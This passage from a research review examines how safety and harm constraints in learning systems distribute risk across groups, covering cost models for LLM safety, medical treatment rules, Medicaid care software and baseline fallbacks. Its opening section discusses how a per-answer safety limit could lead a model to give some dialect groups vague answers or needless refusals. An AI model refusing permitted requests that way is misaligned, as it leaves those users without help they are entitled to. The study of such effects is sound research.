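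A limit on every answer makes errors of this kind more serious for the people they affect. Suppose the cost model adds 3 points to answers about a subject that one group often asks about. A safe answer with a true cost of −2 then scores 1. Under an average limit, safe answers elsewhere can offset the error. RePO penalizes the answer every time, and the model may learn to give this group vague answers or refusals. If the cost model instead subtracts 3 points, an unsafe answer with a true cost of 2 scores −1 and passes, so the group gets less protection than others under the same limit.

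Studies have found such differences in reward models, which developers train in a similar way. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English. Reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on average for the African American Language texts, and they often preferred the mainstream version. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) finds that most of the reward models it tests score paired texts differently by dialect, but the dialect they favour depends on the task. These results don't show that cost models have the same fault, but they are reasons to check.

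None of the seven papers on safety limits reports results by user group or dialect. Peng and colleagues break down their results by the subject of the prompt instead, as do Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues in their work on probability guarantees. Ji and colleagues leave "contextual fairness" to future work. It is therefore unknown whether a limit on every answer protects speakers of different dialects equally well.

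Researchers could find out by writing the same requests in several dialects and comparing how often each version gets an unsafe answer or a needless refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) similarly compares languages, testing four safety-trained models against copies whose tendency to refuse has been removed, to measure how much usefulness users of each language lose through safety training. An equivalent study of safety limits would compare a model trained under an average limit with one trained under a limit on every answer, and would have human judges assess the answers instead of the cost model used in training.

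## Medical treatment rules: who is harmed when the average improves

A treatment rule specifies which patients should get a treatment, based on features such as age, sex and test results. Two patients with the same recorded features can respond to a drug in opposite ways, and the rule cannot distinguish between them. An instance-level constraint protects only the average outcome among patients with the same recorded features, so it can allow a new treatment that kills some of them.

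### A drug that saves some men and kills others

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients given the drug survive, compared with 21% of those not given it, and these rates are the same for women and men. Suppose the old policy gave nobody the drug and the new policy gives it to everyone. If sex is the only recorded feature, an instance-level constraint with tolerance α requires each sex's survival rate under the new policy to be at least (1 − α) times 21%. The new policy meets this requirement for both sexes, even when α is zero.

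However, the gain of 28 percentage points comes about in very different ways. The first two rows of the table are Mueller and Pearl's results, and the other two follow from the trial's survival rates.

| Effect of the drug | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| It saves them | 28% | 49% |
| It kills them | 0% | 21% |
| They survive with or without it | 21% | 0% |
| They die with or without it | 51% | 30% |

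The trial alone could not have revealed this difference. Mueller and Pearl add an imaginary survey of patients who chose for themselves, in which 70% of each sex took the drug. Among the men, 70% of those who took it survived, and so did 70% of those who avoided it. For every 100 men, the two sources fit together as follows:

1. In the survey, 70 men take the drug and 49 of them survive. According to the trial, 49 would survive if all 100 took it. The takers already account for all 49, so the 30 avoiders would all die if they took the drug.
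2. Of the 30 avoiders, 21 survive without the drug. It would therefore kill these 21.
3. According to the trial, 21 would survive if none of the 100 took the drug. The avoiders account for all 21, so the 70 takers would all die without it. The drug therefore saves the 49 takers who survive.

Among the women who took the drug, only 27% survived. The same reasoning applied to their figures shows that it harms none of them.

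Real data would rarely fit together so neatly. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, remark that the patients in this example are exceptionally good at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them. The calculation also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kinds of people. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider this highly implausible, citing an arthritis trial with two parts. The parts had nearly identical designs, but their patients differed in important ways from the start, and a survey and a trial would usually differ more.

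### Why nobody can observe the harm

A doctor who gives a patient a drug sees whether he lives or dies, but not what would have happened without it. A larger trial does not help, because each patient still shows only one of the two outcomes. Mueller and Pearl give an example in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The trial results would be the same whether the drug did nothing or saved 10% of patients and killed another 10%.

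A trial can still limit the possibilities. Let p_old be the chance of a good outcome under the old policy and p_new the chance under the new one. The new policy harms a patient if the outcome would have been good under the old policy and is bad under the new one. The share of such patients cannot exceed the share who do well under the old policy, which is p_old. It also cannot exceed the share who do badly under the new policy, which is 1 − p_new. So:

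> share harmed ≤ min(p_old, 1 − p_new)

For Mueller and Pearl's drug, the largest possible share of patients harmed is min(0.21, 0.51) = 0.21. Dawid and Senn calculate that the trial alone is consistent with any share from 0 to 21%. The women and men are at opposite ends of this range, so the trial data cannot support a tighter bound without further assumptions.

The same reasoning shows what an instance-level constraint controls when the outcome is a yes or no. The average gain, p_new − p_old, equals the share of people who benefit minus the share the policy harms. The constraint can therefore be rewritten as:

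> share harmed − share who benefit ≤ α × p_old

The constraint limits only how far harm may exceed benefit. If survival is 50% under both policies, the new policy satisfies the constraint with a tolerance of zero, but it could be killing anywhere from none of the patients to half of them. Similarly, if the success rate for some kind of video upload stays at 80%, up to 20% of uploads could be failing that would have succeeded at the old quality, offset by an equal number that succeed now but would have failed before.

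### Should the men get the drug?

The case for treating the men is that more of them survive. Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean that a drug must be at least three times as likely to save a patient as to kill him. Because 49% is less than three times 21%, this doctor would withhold the drug, and only 21% of the men would survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how withholding it could be ethical.

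Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether the principle requires such a rule. A doctor can save a life by withholding the drug from a man it would kill or by giving it to a man it would save. A rule that gives more weight to the first case treats a death the doctor causes as worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. They note that when outcomes are uncertain, medical ethics often asks doctors to follow a standard of due care instead. A treatment that does as well as the alternative in trials can meet this standard, even if some patients would have done better without it.

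Mueller and Pearl regard a 21% chance that the drug will kill a man as "a serious cause for concern". In another of their examples, the drug relieves pain, and 10% of patients die with or without it. Patients with mild pain might gladly take the drug if it has no effect on survival, but refuse it if it saves 10% and kills 10%. A patient's overall risk of dying is 10% either way, though, so the refusal makes sense only if dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease. Some patients may feel that way, and a doctor may feel more responsible for deaths from a prescription. But a man who knows only the figures in the main example would lower his chance of survival by 28 percentage points if he refused the drug.

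Knowing that the drug harms some men is more useful as a reason to find out which men it kills. Mueller and Pearl calculate that 70% of the men would survive if doctors could identify those men and withhold the drug from them. In their example, doctors could do this by asking each man whether he would choose the drug, because Sarvet and Stensrud point out that this preference completely separates the men it saves from the men it kills. The drug raises survival from 0 to 70% among men who would choose it and lowers survival from 70% to 0 among men who would avoid it.

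If the doctors record this preference, the avoiders become a separate context, and the instance-level constraint forbids giving them the drug at any tolerance below 100%. Harm that was hidden within one context is now visible as a loss for the avoiders. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that combining the two kinds of data establishes that a treatment must harm somebody if and only if it also establishes that the treatment worsens the average outcome for either those who would choose it or those who would not.

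### Three ways to limit the harm rate

Doctors usually lack such a marker and know only that harm is possible. Three recent methods therefore cap the *harm rate*, the share of people who end up worse off than they would have been under the baseline policy. This cap is the *harm limit*. All three methods maximize the average outcome within the limit and can use the worst-case bound in place of the true harm rate, which is unknown.

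Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, compare two groups of patients. A drug benefits 80% of the first group and harms 20%. It benefits 60% of the second group and has no effect on the rest. The average gain is 60 points in both, so a rule based only on averages treats the groups alike. Wu and colleagues prove that the best rule under a harm limit gives the treatment only where the share who benefit exceeds some multiple of the share harmed. A stricter limit requires a larger multiple.

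They offer three ways to apply the rule when the true harm is unknown. The most cautious uses the worst-case bound for every kind of patient. The second is slightly less cautious and caps the bound where it is unusually high. The third uses expert knowledge about how the two possible outcomes are related. For example, generally healthy patients may be more likely to do well with or without a drug, which would make the outcomes positively correlated. If the outcomes are positively correlated or unrelated among patients with the same features, the bound falls to p_old × (1 − p_new). For Mueller and Pearl's drug, this would be 0.21 × 0.51, or about 11% instead of 21%. But this lower bound would be wrong for the men, whose outcomes are negatively correlated.

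As the sample grows, the estimated rule is guaranteed to approach the best one, provided that the estimates of benefit and harm are accurate. In simulations with 1,000 people and a harm limit of 5%, a rule based only on average gains had a harm rate of about 15%. The proposed methods reduced this to about 5%, while the share of good outcomes fell only from 56% to 52%. When the experts wrongly assumed a small positive correlation, the harm rate was slightly above the limit.

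Wu and colleagues also reanalysed records of 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The outcome was survival beyond 30 days. A rule based on average gains would have given the catheter to 75% of patients. With a harm limit of 5%, the most cautious rule would have given it to roughly 40%, about the same share as the doctors did, but to different patients. Estimated survival was higher under this rule than under the doctors' decisions, and estimated harm was lower. These estimates depend on the 50 recorded patient characteristics capturing everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and survival.

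The method of Scauda and colleagues can choose among several treatments. For each group of patients on each treatment, it calculates a *priority score*:

> priority score = average gain from the best treatment ÷ worst-case harm from switching to it

The policy-maker switches the groups with the highest scores first and stops when the total worst-case harm reaches the limit. For yes-or-no outcomes, Scauda and colleagues prove that no other way of changing the policy gives a better average within the same limit. They also prove that patients who switch should move directly to the best treatment for their group, because moving them to a merely better one would use the limit less efficiently. Both results assume that the success rate of every treatment in every group is known.

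Scauda and colleagues applied the score to real data from 987 patients in I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that compares many treatments across several types of tumour. The outcome was whether the treatment eliminated the cancer before surgery. Ranking by average gain gave considerably different results from ranking by gain relative to worst-case harm. But in simulations with groups as small as those in the trial, the method correctly identified only about half of the three or six highest-priority groups. They present the analysis as an illustration, not clinical advice.

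Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, address this uncertainty with a guaranteed limit on the probability that a new person both receives the treatment and is worse off for it. The guarantee holds for samples of any size, even if the software's predictions are poor. With a limit of 2.5% and 1,000 new people, the expected number harmed is at most 25. The guarantee requires that the data come from an experiment with known odds of treatment and that the new people come from the same population.

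The method treats each decision as a test of the hypothesis that the treatment would harm this person:

1. It uses part of the experimental data to learn a score that ranks people by their expected gain relative to their worst-case harm.
2. In the rest of the data, it flags everyone whom the treatment could have harmed. These are the treated people with a bad outcome and the untreated people with a good one.
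3. For a new person, it counts the flagged people who rank at least as high, adds one, and divides by the number of people in this second part plus one.
4. It gives the treatment only if the result is no higher than the harm limit.

With 999 people in the second part and a limit of 5%, a new person gets the treatment if no more than 49 flagged people rank at least as high. Many flags are false alarms, since a treated person with a bad outcome might have had one without the treatment. To reduce false alarms, the method uses treated people where 1 − p_new appears to be the smaller term in the worst-case bound, and untreated people where p_old appears smaller. With accurate predictions and enough data, the policy approaches the best average outcome possible under the worst-case limit.

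Jin and Egami tested the method in simulations designed so that the true harm equalled the worst case. The method kept the harm rate at or below the 10% limit, while three other methods exceeded it. One did not account for harm, another relied on accurate predictions, and the third assumed that the two possible outcomes were not negatively correlated.

The method was then applied to an experiment in which ChatGPT was instructed to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. A control group had a neutral conversation. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards. A person counts as harmed if their score would have been below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. The table gives the estimates for 667 people whose data was not used for learning.

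| Policy | People given the persuasive conversation | Estimated worst-case harm | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation for everyone | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Persuasive conversation for everyone | 667 | 3.92% | 27.4% |
| Learned policy with a harm limit of 2.5% | 605 | 2.47% | 25.4% |

The learned policy kept most of the benefit and excluded only 62 people. The harm estimates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the proof and the simulations are better evidence than this experiment that the method stays within its limit.

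### How a small group can bear all the harm

A harm limit caps the share of the whole population that a policy may harm, regardless of who is harmed. A limit of 5% therefore permits a policy that harms everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the population.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients carry a gene variant that their doctors do not record. Under the old treatment, 800 patients survive, including all 50 carriers. Under the new one, all 950 patients without the variant survive and all 50 carriers die. Survival rises from 80% to 95%, so the new treatment satisfies the instance-level constraint. The worst-case harm is min(0.80, 0.05) = 5%, so it also satisfies a harm limit of 5%. The actual harm equals this worst case, and all of it falls on the carriers.

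If the doctors recorded the variant, the carriers would form their own context. Their average outcome would fall under the new treatment, so a rule that maximises the average would leave them on the old one. But harm can also be concentrated in a recorded group whose average improves. Suppose a group makes up 12.5% of the population and its survival rises from 40% to 60%. Up to 40% of its members could be worse off, which is 5% of the whole population. If the policy changes nothing for anyone else, it meets the limit even then.

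A separate harm limit for each group would prevent this. Jin and Egami suggest running their method separately on each group's data. This protects small groups but can deprive them of a useful treatment. With n comparable people in a group's data, the lowest result the test can give is 1/(n + 1), so under a limit of 5%, nobody in the group can receive the treatment until its data contain at least 19 comparable people. Under a limit of 2.5%, the minimum is 39.

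### Why the better off can come first

The priority score of Scauda and colleagues has another consequence for fairness. Their numerical example has two groups (A and B in the table) and three treatments, and the six combinations of group and current treatment are equally common. In each group, a third of the people already receive the best treatment for them. The table shows the rest.

| Group and current success rate | Success rate on the best treatment | Average gain | Worst-case harm | Priority score |
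|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 |
| A, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
| B, 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 |
| B, 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 |

The people in group A with a success rate of 0.15 are the worst off and have the most to gain, yet they rank behind both sets of people in group B. The best treatment fails only 5% of group B, so at most 5% of them can lose from the switch. It fails 35% of group A, so all of the 15% who do well now might be among those it fails.

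The ranking matters most when the harm limit is tight, and in this example a tighter limit leaves the worse-off group further behind. Switching both sets of people in group B could, in the worst case, harm about 1.7% of the population (0.05 ÷ 6 for each set). If the limit is set at that level, group B's average success rate rises from 72% to 95% while group A's stays at 33%, so the gap grows from 38 to 62 points. With a limit of 7.5%, everyone can switch to the best treatment. Group A's rate then rises to 65%, and the gap shrinks to 30 points.

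If group A came first, the same 1.7% of worst-case harm would be enough to switch only two-thirds of the people with a success rate of 0.15. The average for the whole population would then rise by about 5.6 points, compared with 11.7 points if group B came first.

Harm limits sometimes favour the worse off. People with very poor prospects have little to lose, so their worst-case harm is also small. A group whose success rate could rise from 0.02 to 0.40 would have a score of 19 and rank above everyone in the table. In the breast cancer data, patients with triple-negative tumours were among the top priorities, and only 19% of those on the control treatment had responded. The ranking also depends on what the policy-maker assumes about harm. If they assume that the two possible outcomes are not negatively correlated, the people at 0.15 move from third place to second.

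Scauda and colleagues argue that harm from a change and the fairness of the final distribution are separate but complementary moral questions. The first is about "who bears the losses created by social change", and the second is about how advantages are distributed. The harm limit applies to people whom the change would make worse off, who need not be the worst off overall.

The distinction is sound and explains why the ranking is not simply a mistake. But a health service that sets a harm limit also decides who gets the better treatment first, even if unintentionally. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not guarantee protection for every individual or subgroup. A health service could add a fairness constraint or set separate harm limits for subgroups, but it generally could not then rank patients by a single score.

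## A Medicaid care programme: one safety threshold for several patient groups

Researchers have tested two kinds of safety limit using records from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The company Waymark supports Medicaid members who have chronic illnesses, mental health problems or social needs. Each week its care teams decide whom to contact, whether to phone or visit, and when to follow up. Staff time is limited, and badly chosen contact can harm patients, for example if the team doesn't notice in time that someone needs a doctor.

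Waymark's researchers trained software to suggest the next step in a patient's care, using records of past decisions without experimenting on patients. Their first method, HACO, uses one safety threshold for everyone, and their second, FG-FARL, uses a separate threshold for each patient group.

### One threshold for everyone

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe HACO in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*. Their data cover 2,772,392 decisions, or "steps", about 168,126 patients. At each step the care team took one of nine kinds of action, such as a text message or a home visit. Harm means an unplanned emergency department visit or hospital admission soon afterwards.

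The method works as follows:

1. A simple statistical model estimates the risk of harm at each step. Its main inputs are how far the patient's record has run and whether the previous step ended in harm.
2. The researchers apply the model to steps that they kept out of its training. They set the threshold so that 90% of the estimated risks fall below it, which put it at about 3.8%.
3. They label every step above the threshold unsafe and remove it.
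4. They train the policy on the remaining steps.

About 87.9% of steps passed. Harm followed 1.15% of these, compared with 1.82% of all steps. Harm therefore followed about 6.7% of the removed steps, which account for about 44% of all recorded harm, so the model is fairly good at finding risky situations. But the drop from 1.82% to 1.15% does not mean that the policy would prevent any harm, because the hospital visits in the removed records still happened.

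The estimated risk depends only on the patient's situation, so all nine actions get the same score. The filter therefore passes them all or blocks them all, although Basu and colleagues present it as a screen on actions. Facebook's filter estimated the chance of success separately for each picture quality and compared it with the baseline's, but HACO makes no comparison with a baseline. If better care cut one patient's risk from 8% to 5%, that patient would still be above the threshold, while another whose risk tripled from 1% to 3% would still be below it.

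The threshold is the same absolute limit for everyone, but its level depends on how many steps the researchers want to keep, not on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

### A threshold for each group

A single threshold can treat groups unequally if one is sicker than another. If 95% of younger patients' steps pass the threshold but only 75% of older patients' steps do, the policy learns less from older patients. Older patients also get less help if the software withholds its advice in unsafe situations, an option the researchers mention.

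The same team, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, introduced FG-FARL to deal with this. They use two measures. A group's *coverage* is the share of its steps that pass the filter, and its *harm* is the share of those passing steps that an emergency visit or admission follows. FG-FARL can work towards either:

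- In coverage mode, each group gets the threshold that lets about 90% of its own steps pass. In the example, the threshold for older patients would rise and the one for younger patients would fall.
- In harm mode, the researchers take the harm rate among steps that pass the single threshold and add a margin to get a cap. Each group then gets the highest threshold that keeps its harm rate within the cap.

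These aims can conflict, because equal coverage means accepting riskier steps from the sicker group, while an equal cap on harm may let fewer of its steps pass.

In coverage mode, 87.5% to 88.1% of steps passed in each racial group, and harm followed 1.1% to 1.2% of those steps. The paper's tables do not give coverage by group under the single threshold, so they do not show how much the separate thresholds improved on it.

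In harm mode, between 99.6% and 99.7% of steps passed in every racial group, with harm rates of 1.6% to 1.8%. Nearly every step could pass because the margin of two percentage points put the cap at about 3.1%, while the harm rate for all steps was only 1.8%.

Small groups are a difficulty for any method of this kind. If a group has fewer than 200 steps for setting its threshold, FG-FARL gives it the single threshold, which mostly reflects other people's records. Above that size the guarantee still depends on the amount of data. For a target of 90% and n steps, the paper's theorem implies that, with 95% probability, the group's true coverage is at least:

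> 0.90 − √(ln 40 ÷ 2n)

This is about 89% for a group with 20,000 steps, but only about 80% for a group with 200.

### What the estimates show

The researchers compared their policies with one that imitates past practice. They scored each policy by its expected penalty for harm over a patient's record, so values closer to zero are better. With thresholds by age group, the simplest estimate was −0.165941 for both HACO and FG-FARL and −0.165938 for imitation. A more elaborate estimate for FG-FARL was −0.157, with a 95% interval from −0.171 to −0.144. A version of imitation that gives more weight to groups with low coverage scored −0.158, with an interval from −0.172 to −0.143.

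These near-ties are probably weak evidence about safety thresholds. FG-FARL's policy also learns by predicting what the care teams did, so it differs from imitation mainly in which records it uses. The largest weight on any patient feature in the published policy is 0.004 on a standardised scale, so its suggestions barely vary from patient to patient. In the HACO study, the imitation policy predicted the team's actual choice 11.1% of the time, no better than picking one of the nine actions at random. Basu and colleagues warn against reading much into the identical values, which they attribute to rare harms and a deliberately simple estimator.

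The table combines the two studies' results by race. The recorded outcomes and p-values come from the HACO study. The p-values are from tests of whether each group's average differs from that of "Other", the largest group.

| Group | Recorded outcome | p-value | Estimate under FG-FARL (95% interval) | Patient records in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.1503 | < 0.001 | −0.123 (−0.153 to −0.095) | 430 |
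| White | −0.1765 | < 0.001 | −0.127 (−0.151 to −0.107) | 713 |
| Asian | −0.1987 | < 0.001 | −0.156 (−0.224 to −0.103) | 99 |
| Hispanic | −0.2055 | < 0.001 | −0.199 (−0.273 to −0.130) | 111 |
| Other | −0.2183 | Reference group | −0.206 (−0.235 to −0.180) | 647 |

The small p-values relate to gaps under past practice and cannot show whether the learned policy would widen or narrow them. The FG-FARL study also reports p-values by race, from 0.950 to 0.994, but these appear to compare FG-FARL with the reweighted imitation policy within each group. They provide no evidence that the choice between the two matters to any group.

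Recorded outcomes were also worse for men than for women (p < 0.001), although the researchers counted patients of unknown sex as men. No age group differed significantly from the youngest. The group sizes for age and race each add up to about 266,460, far more than the 168,126 patients in the study, and the paper does not explain why. The outcome measure also makes a group look safer if its members find it harder to reach a hospital, because they will have fewer recorded visits.

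All these figures are estimates from past records. No care team used the policy, so the studies cannot show that it would reduce harm or make care fairer. All seven authors work at Waymark, which gives them an interest in a favourable result.

### Why people with few records stay at the baseline

The table's interval for Asian patients is almost three times as wide as that for white patients because it is based on 99 records rather than 713. Such differences matter in practice when a policy may depart from the baseline only if the worst plausible estimate is good enough.

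Many safe learning methods work this way, including those of Kazerouni and colleagues and of Moradipari and colleagues. Because of this caution, the strict algorithm in Facebook's artificial test hardly left the baseline.

Suppose two groups both have a success rate of 0.70 under the baseline policy. With a tolerance α of 0.05, the floor for each is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. A new action has succeeded 75% of the time in both groups, but there are 5,000 records of it in one group and only 50 in the other. The lower end of a standard 95% interval for n records is:

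> 0.75 − 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ n)

| Records of the new action | Lower bound | Above the floor of 0.665? | Action taken | Success rate if the true rate is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.74 | Yes | New | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.63 | No | Baseline | 0.70 |

The groups started out equal and would benefit equally from the new action, but a gap of 0.05 has opened solely because the amount of data differs between groups. Nobody is worse off than before, so the policy has not violated the constraint.

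If its success rate stayed at 75%, the smaller group would need about 100 records to pass, or about 290 with a tolerance of zero. A stricter tolerance therefore protects everyone more against loss, but keeps small groups at the baseline for longer.

The gap can last because ruling out an action also prevents the software from learning more about it. Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm reduces this problem by adding small random variations to the baseline action. Software that learns only from existing records cannot try such variations, so the group will have 50 records until somebody collects more.

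*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives an explicit rule for falling back on the baseline policy when learning from existing records. If an action has been rare in some situation, the new policy must use it there exactly as often as the baseline did. A looser version lets the policy use the action less often than the baseline, but never more. The policy can then stop using a bad action for people in uncommon situations, but it cannot make more use of a promising one that the baseline seldom used.

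*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. The method finds the policy that performs best in the data, along with others that perform nearly as well. Where these policies disagree, it can abstain, and the baseline can then decide. Two policies that differ only in how they treat a small group will perform almost equally well overall, so the data often cannot rule either out. The small group is then especially likely to stay with the baseline.

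### What happens in practice

Research on risk scores for arrested people shows that a cautious method can often end up keeping the existing policy. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use a scoring system to help decide whether to release people before trial. Anyone with four or more points is flagged as at elevated risk of committing a violent crime. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) used 1,891 cases in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* to look for a better rule that would be no worse than the existing one, even under the least favourable assumptions consistent with the data.

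If a violent crime is considered less than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the method raises the cutoff from four points to six, which reduces the number of people flagged by 95%. Otherwise, the cutoff stays at four. For the separate recommendation on cash bail, the researchers could not improve on the existing rule with reasonable certainty. Some relevant parts of the data contained only two or three cases in which the system had recommended cash bail.

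The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* reports that the method returned to the existing flag sooner when it could use more facts about each person. This is a problem for the remedy suggested by the example of the drug that saves some men and kills others, which is to record more about people. Doing so can reveal harm that an average hides, but it also leaves fewer records for each kind of person.

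Returning to the baseline can harm or help the people concerned. With the violence flag, more people keep a label they might not need. With bail, most of the changes the data could support were towards more cash bail, so keeping the old rule may have spared some people from paying. But the appendix does not break its results down by race or sex, and the safety guarantee covers only the average over all cases.

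A method can also set separate rules for groups without protecting each group. In *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022) study a Colombian student loan scheme in which each region has its own minimum test score for eligibility. They look for new minimums that will not reduce overall college enrolment. One version keeps the total number of eligible students the same, so some regions can gain eligible students only if others lose them.

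The clearest measurements by group come from software that withholds predictions when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested such software on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text. Withholding the uncertain predictions raised average accuracy on all five, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained least. In one task, the software judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

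The software often gave confident but wrong answers for the worst-off groups when it should have declined to answer, which is a different cause from the one in the worked example. A fallback can therefore fail a group by applying too often or by not applying when the group needs it. When the researchers first trained the software to be about equally accurate for all groups, declining uncertain cases improved accuracy for every group.

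None of this directly measures the gap in the worked example. To measure it, researchers would have to count how often a safe policy leaves each group at the baseline and estimate what that group would have gained from the new action. Waymark could do the count with its existing records if it had a policy that compared actions with a baseline.

The difference in treatment may also matter legally. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse credit and reoffending predictions under British law. If a lender hides uncertain predictions from its staff, applicants from groups with less data will more often get a slower, less consistent manual review. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination even though the same uncertainty threshold applies to everyone. They prefer to show staff every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but do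 not know whether this leads to better decisions.

### Is it fairer to experiment on small groups?

Records can show that a new action works only after someone has tried it. One could object that closing the gap in data would unfairly make a small group accept unproven treatment.

In the worked example, the smaller group needs about 50 more trials. Those 50 people can expect 2.5 more successes than under the baseline if the true success rate is 0.75, and 3.5 fewer if it is 0.63. If the trials succeed, there would be about 50 more successes for every 1,000 people in the group who come later. The trials seem worthwhile for the group as a whole, but most of the benefit goes to people who did not take the risk. That matters more if failure means a hospital admission than if it means sending a video again.

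However, the larger group took the same risk, because its 5,000 records also came from people who received an unproven action. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) studies learners who avoid their share of experiments by watching others. In several kinds of problem, such a learner's total loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how long it continues. When the best action depends on the context, the learner generally needs to see the other learners' contexts and results to do this. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) treats how to divide the losses from exploration between groups as a bargaining problem, using a theory by the mathematician John Nash.

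A small group can therefore benefit from a larger group's experience without new experiments, but only if the two respond alike. Pooling their records would immediately resolve the worked example. But if the new action works less well for the smaller group, the pooled data won't show the difference, and that group could fall below its floor.

Better statistical methods can help without shifting risk from one group to another. Cho and colleagues (2024) argue in *CSPI-MT* that weak tests too often force a return to the baseline, and they propose more powerful tests that find more safe improvements at the same error rate. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) criticises methods that penalise an action for being rare in the data even when there are enough records to judge it. In the worked example, 300 records of an action would be enough, even in a dataset of a million.

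Another option is to demand less certainty. With an 80% interval, the level Ben-Michael and colleagues used for the violence flag, the lower bound for 50 records rises to about 0.67 and the new action passes. But the software would then approve harmful actions more often, and most of these mistakes would affect people with few records.

The objection is a good reason not to experiment on a small group without consent, especially where failure is serious, but a weaker reason to leave the group at the baseline indefinitely. A care programme could invite 50 volunteers to try the new action and stop early if the results were poor.

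## Two users under one constraint: how far the gap between them can grow

In the worked example on scarce data, two groups started equal and ended up 0.05 apart because the company had too few records for one of them. A gap can also grow when the company knows every success rate exactly. Suppose two users upload equally often, with success rates of 0.95 and 0.70 under the baseline policy, and the tolerance α is 0.05. Daulton and colleagues wrote that their constraint would not worsen existing inequities by more than α, but it allows the gap between these two users to grow by 30%.

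### What the constraint limits

Let u be the better-off user's success rate under the baseline policy and v the worse-off user's. Their rates under the new policy are u′ and v′. The constraint requires v′ to be at least (1 − α)v, so the new gap, u′ − v′, can be at most u′ − (1 − α)v. Rearranging this gives:

> u′ − v′ ≤ (u − v) + (u′ − u) + αv

The new gap is therefore at most the old gap, plus the better-off user's gain, plus α times the worse-off user's baseline rate.

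If the better-off user rises to 0.99 and the worse-off user drops to the floor of 0.665, the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.035 = 0.325. That is a 30% increase, even though neither user has lost more than 5%. If the better-off user gains nothing, the gap can still reach 0.285, a 14% increase.

The claim about α holds on a narrower reading. If the better-off user gains nothing, the gap grows by at most αv, which cannot exceed α because a success rate cannot exceed 1. Here it grows by 3.5 percentage points, with a tolerance of 5%. The proportional growth has no such limit, because it depends on how small the initial gap was. If two users start with rates of 0.71 and 0.70 and the second drops to 0.665, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.045, which is 4.5 times as large.

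The claim also holds for the ratio between the two users' success rates, again only if the better-off user gains nothing. The worse-off user's rate starts at 73.7% of the better-off user's. If only the worse-off user's rate changes, the ratio can drop to 70%, a relative fall of exactly 5%. If the better-off user's rate also rises to 0.99, the ratio can drop to 67.2%, a relative fall of 8.8%. Each user's own proportional loss is the only thing the constraint caps in every case.

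A company could end up with the wider gap without bad intentions. Moving the two users to 0.99 and 0.665 raises the average success rate from 0.825 to 0.8275, so the change would also pass Facebook's extra test that overall reliability must not fall.

### The gap can also close

Every policy in this table satisfies the constraint at α = 0.05.

| Policy | Better-off user | Worse-off user | Average | Gap |
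|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Better-off gains, worse-off loses | 0.99 | 0.665 | 0.8275 | 0.325 |
| Only the worse-off loses | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.8075 | 0.285 |
| Both lose 5% | 0.9025 | 0.665 | 0.784 | 0.2375 |
| Worse-off catches up | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Since a floor is only a minimum, the worse-off user can catch up completely. The constraint only prevents closing the gap by bringing the better-off user below 0.9025. That matters more where one person's gain has to come out of another's share, as in a fixed school budget. A smaller gap is not always an improvement. When both users lose 5%, the gap shrinks by 5% and nobody is better off.

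Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on the objective. Suppose the constraint permits either of two improvements, but the company has server capacity for only one. The first would raise the better-off user from 0.95 to 0.99, and the second would raise the worse-off user from 0.70 to 0.73. A company that maximises average success chooses the first, and the gap grows to 0.29. A company that counts the worse-off user's gains double chooses the second, and the gap shrinks to 0.22.

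*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an objective designed to raise low performers' results towards those of high performers without making the high performers worse off. But it compares only people with similar starting profiles, so it might never try to raise the results of someone with a slow connection towards those of someone with a fast one.

### Losses that the floor misses

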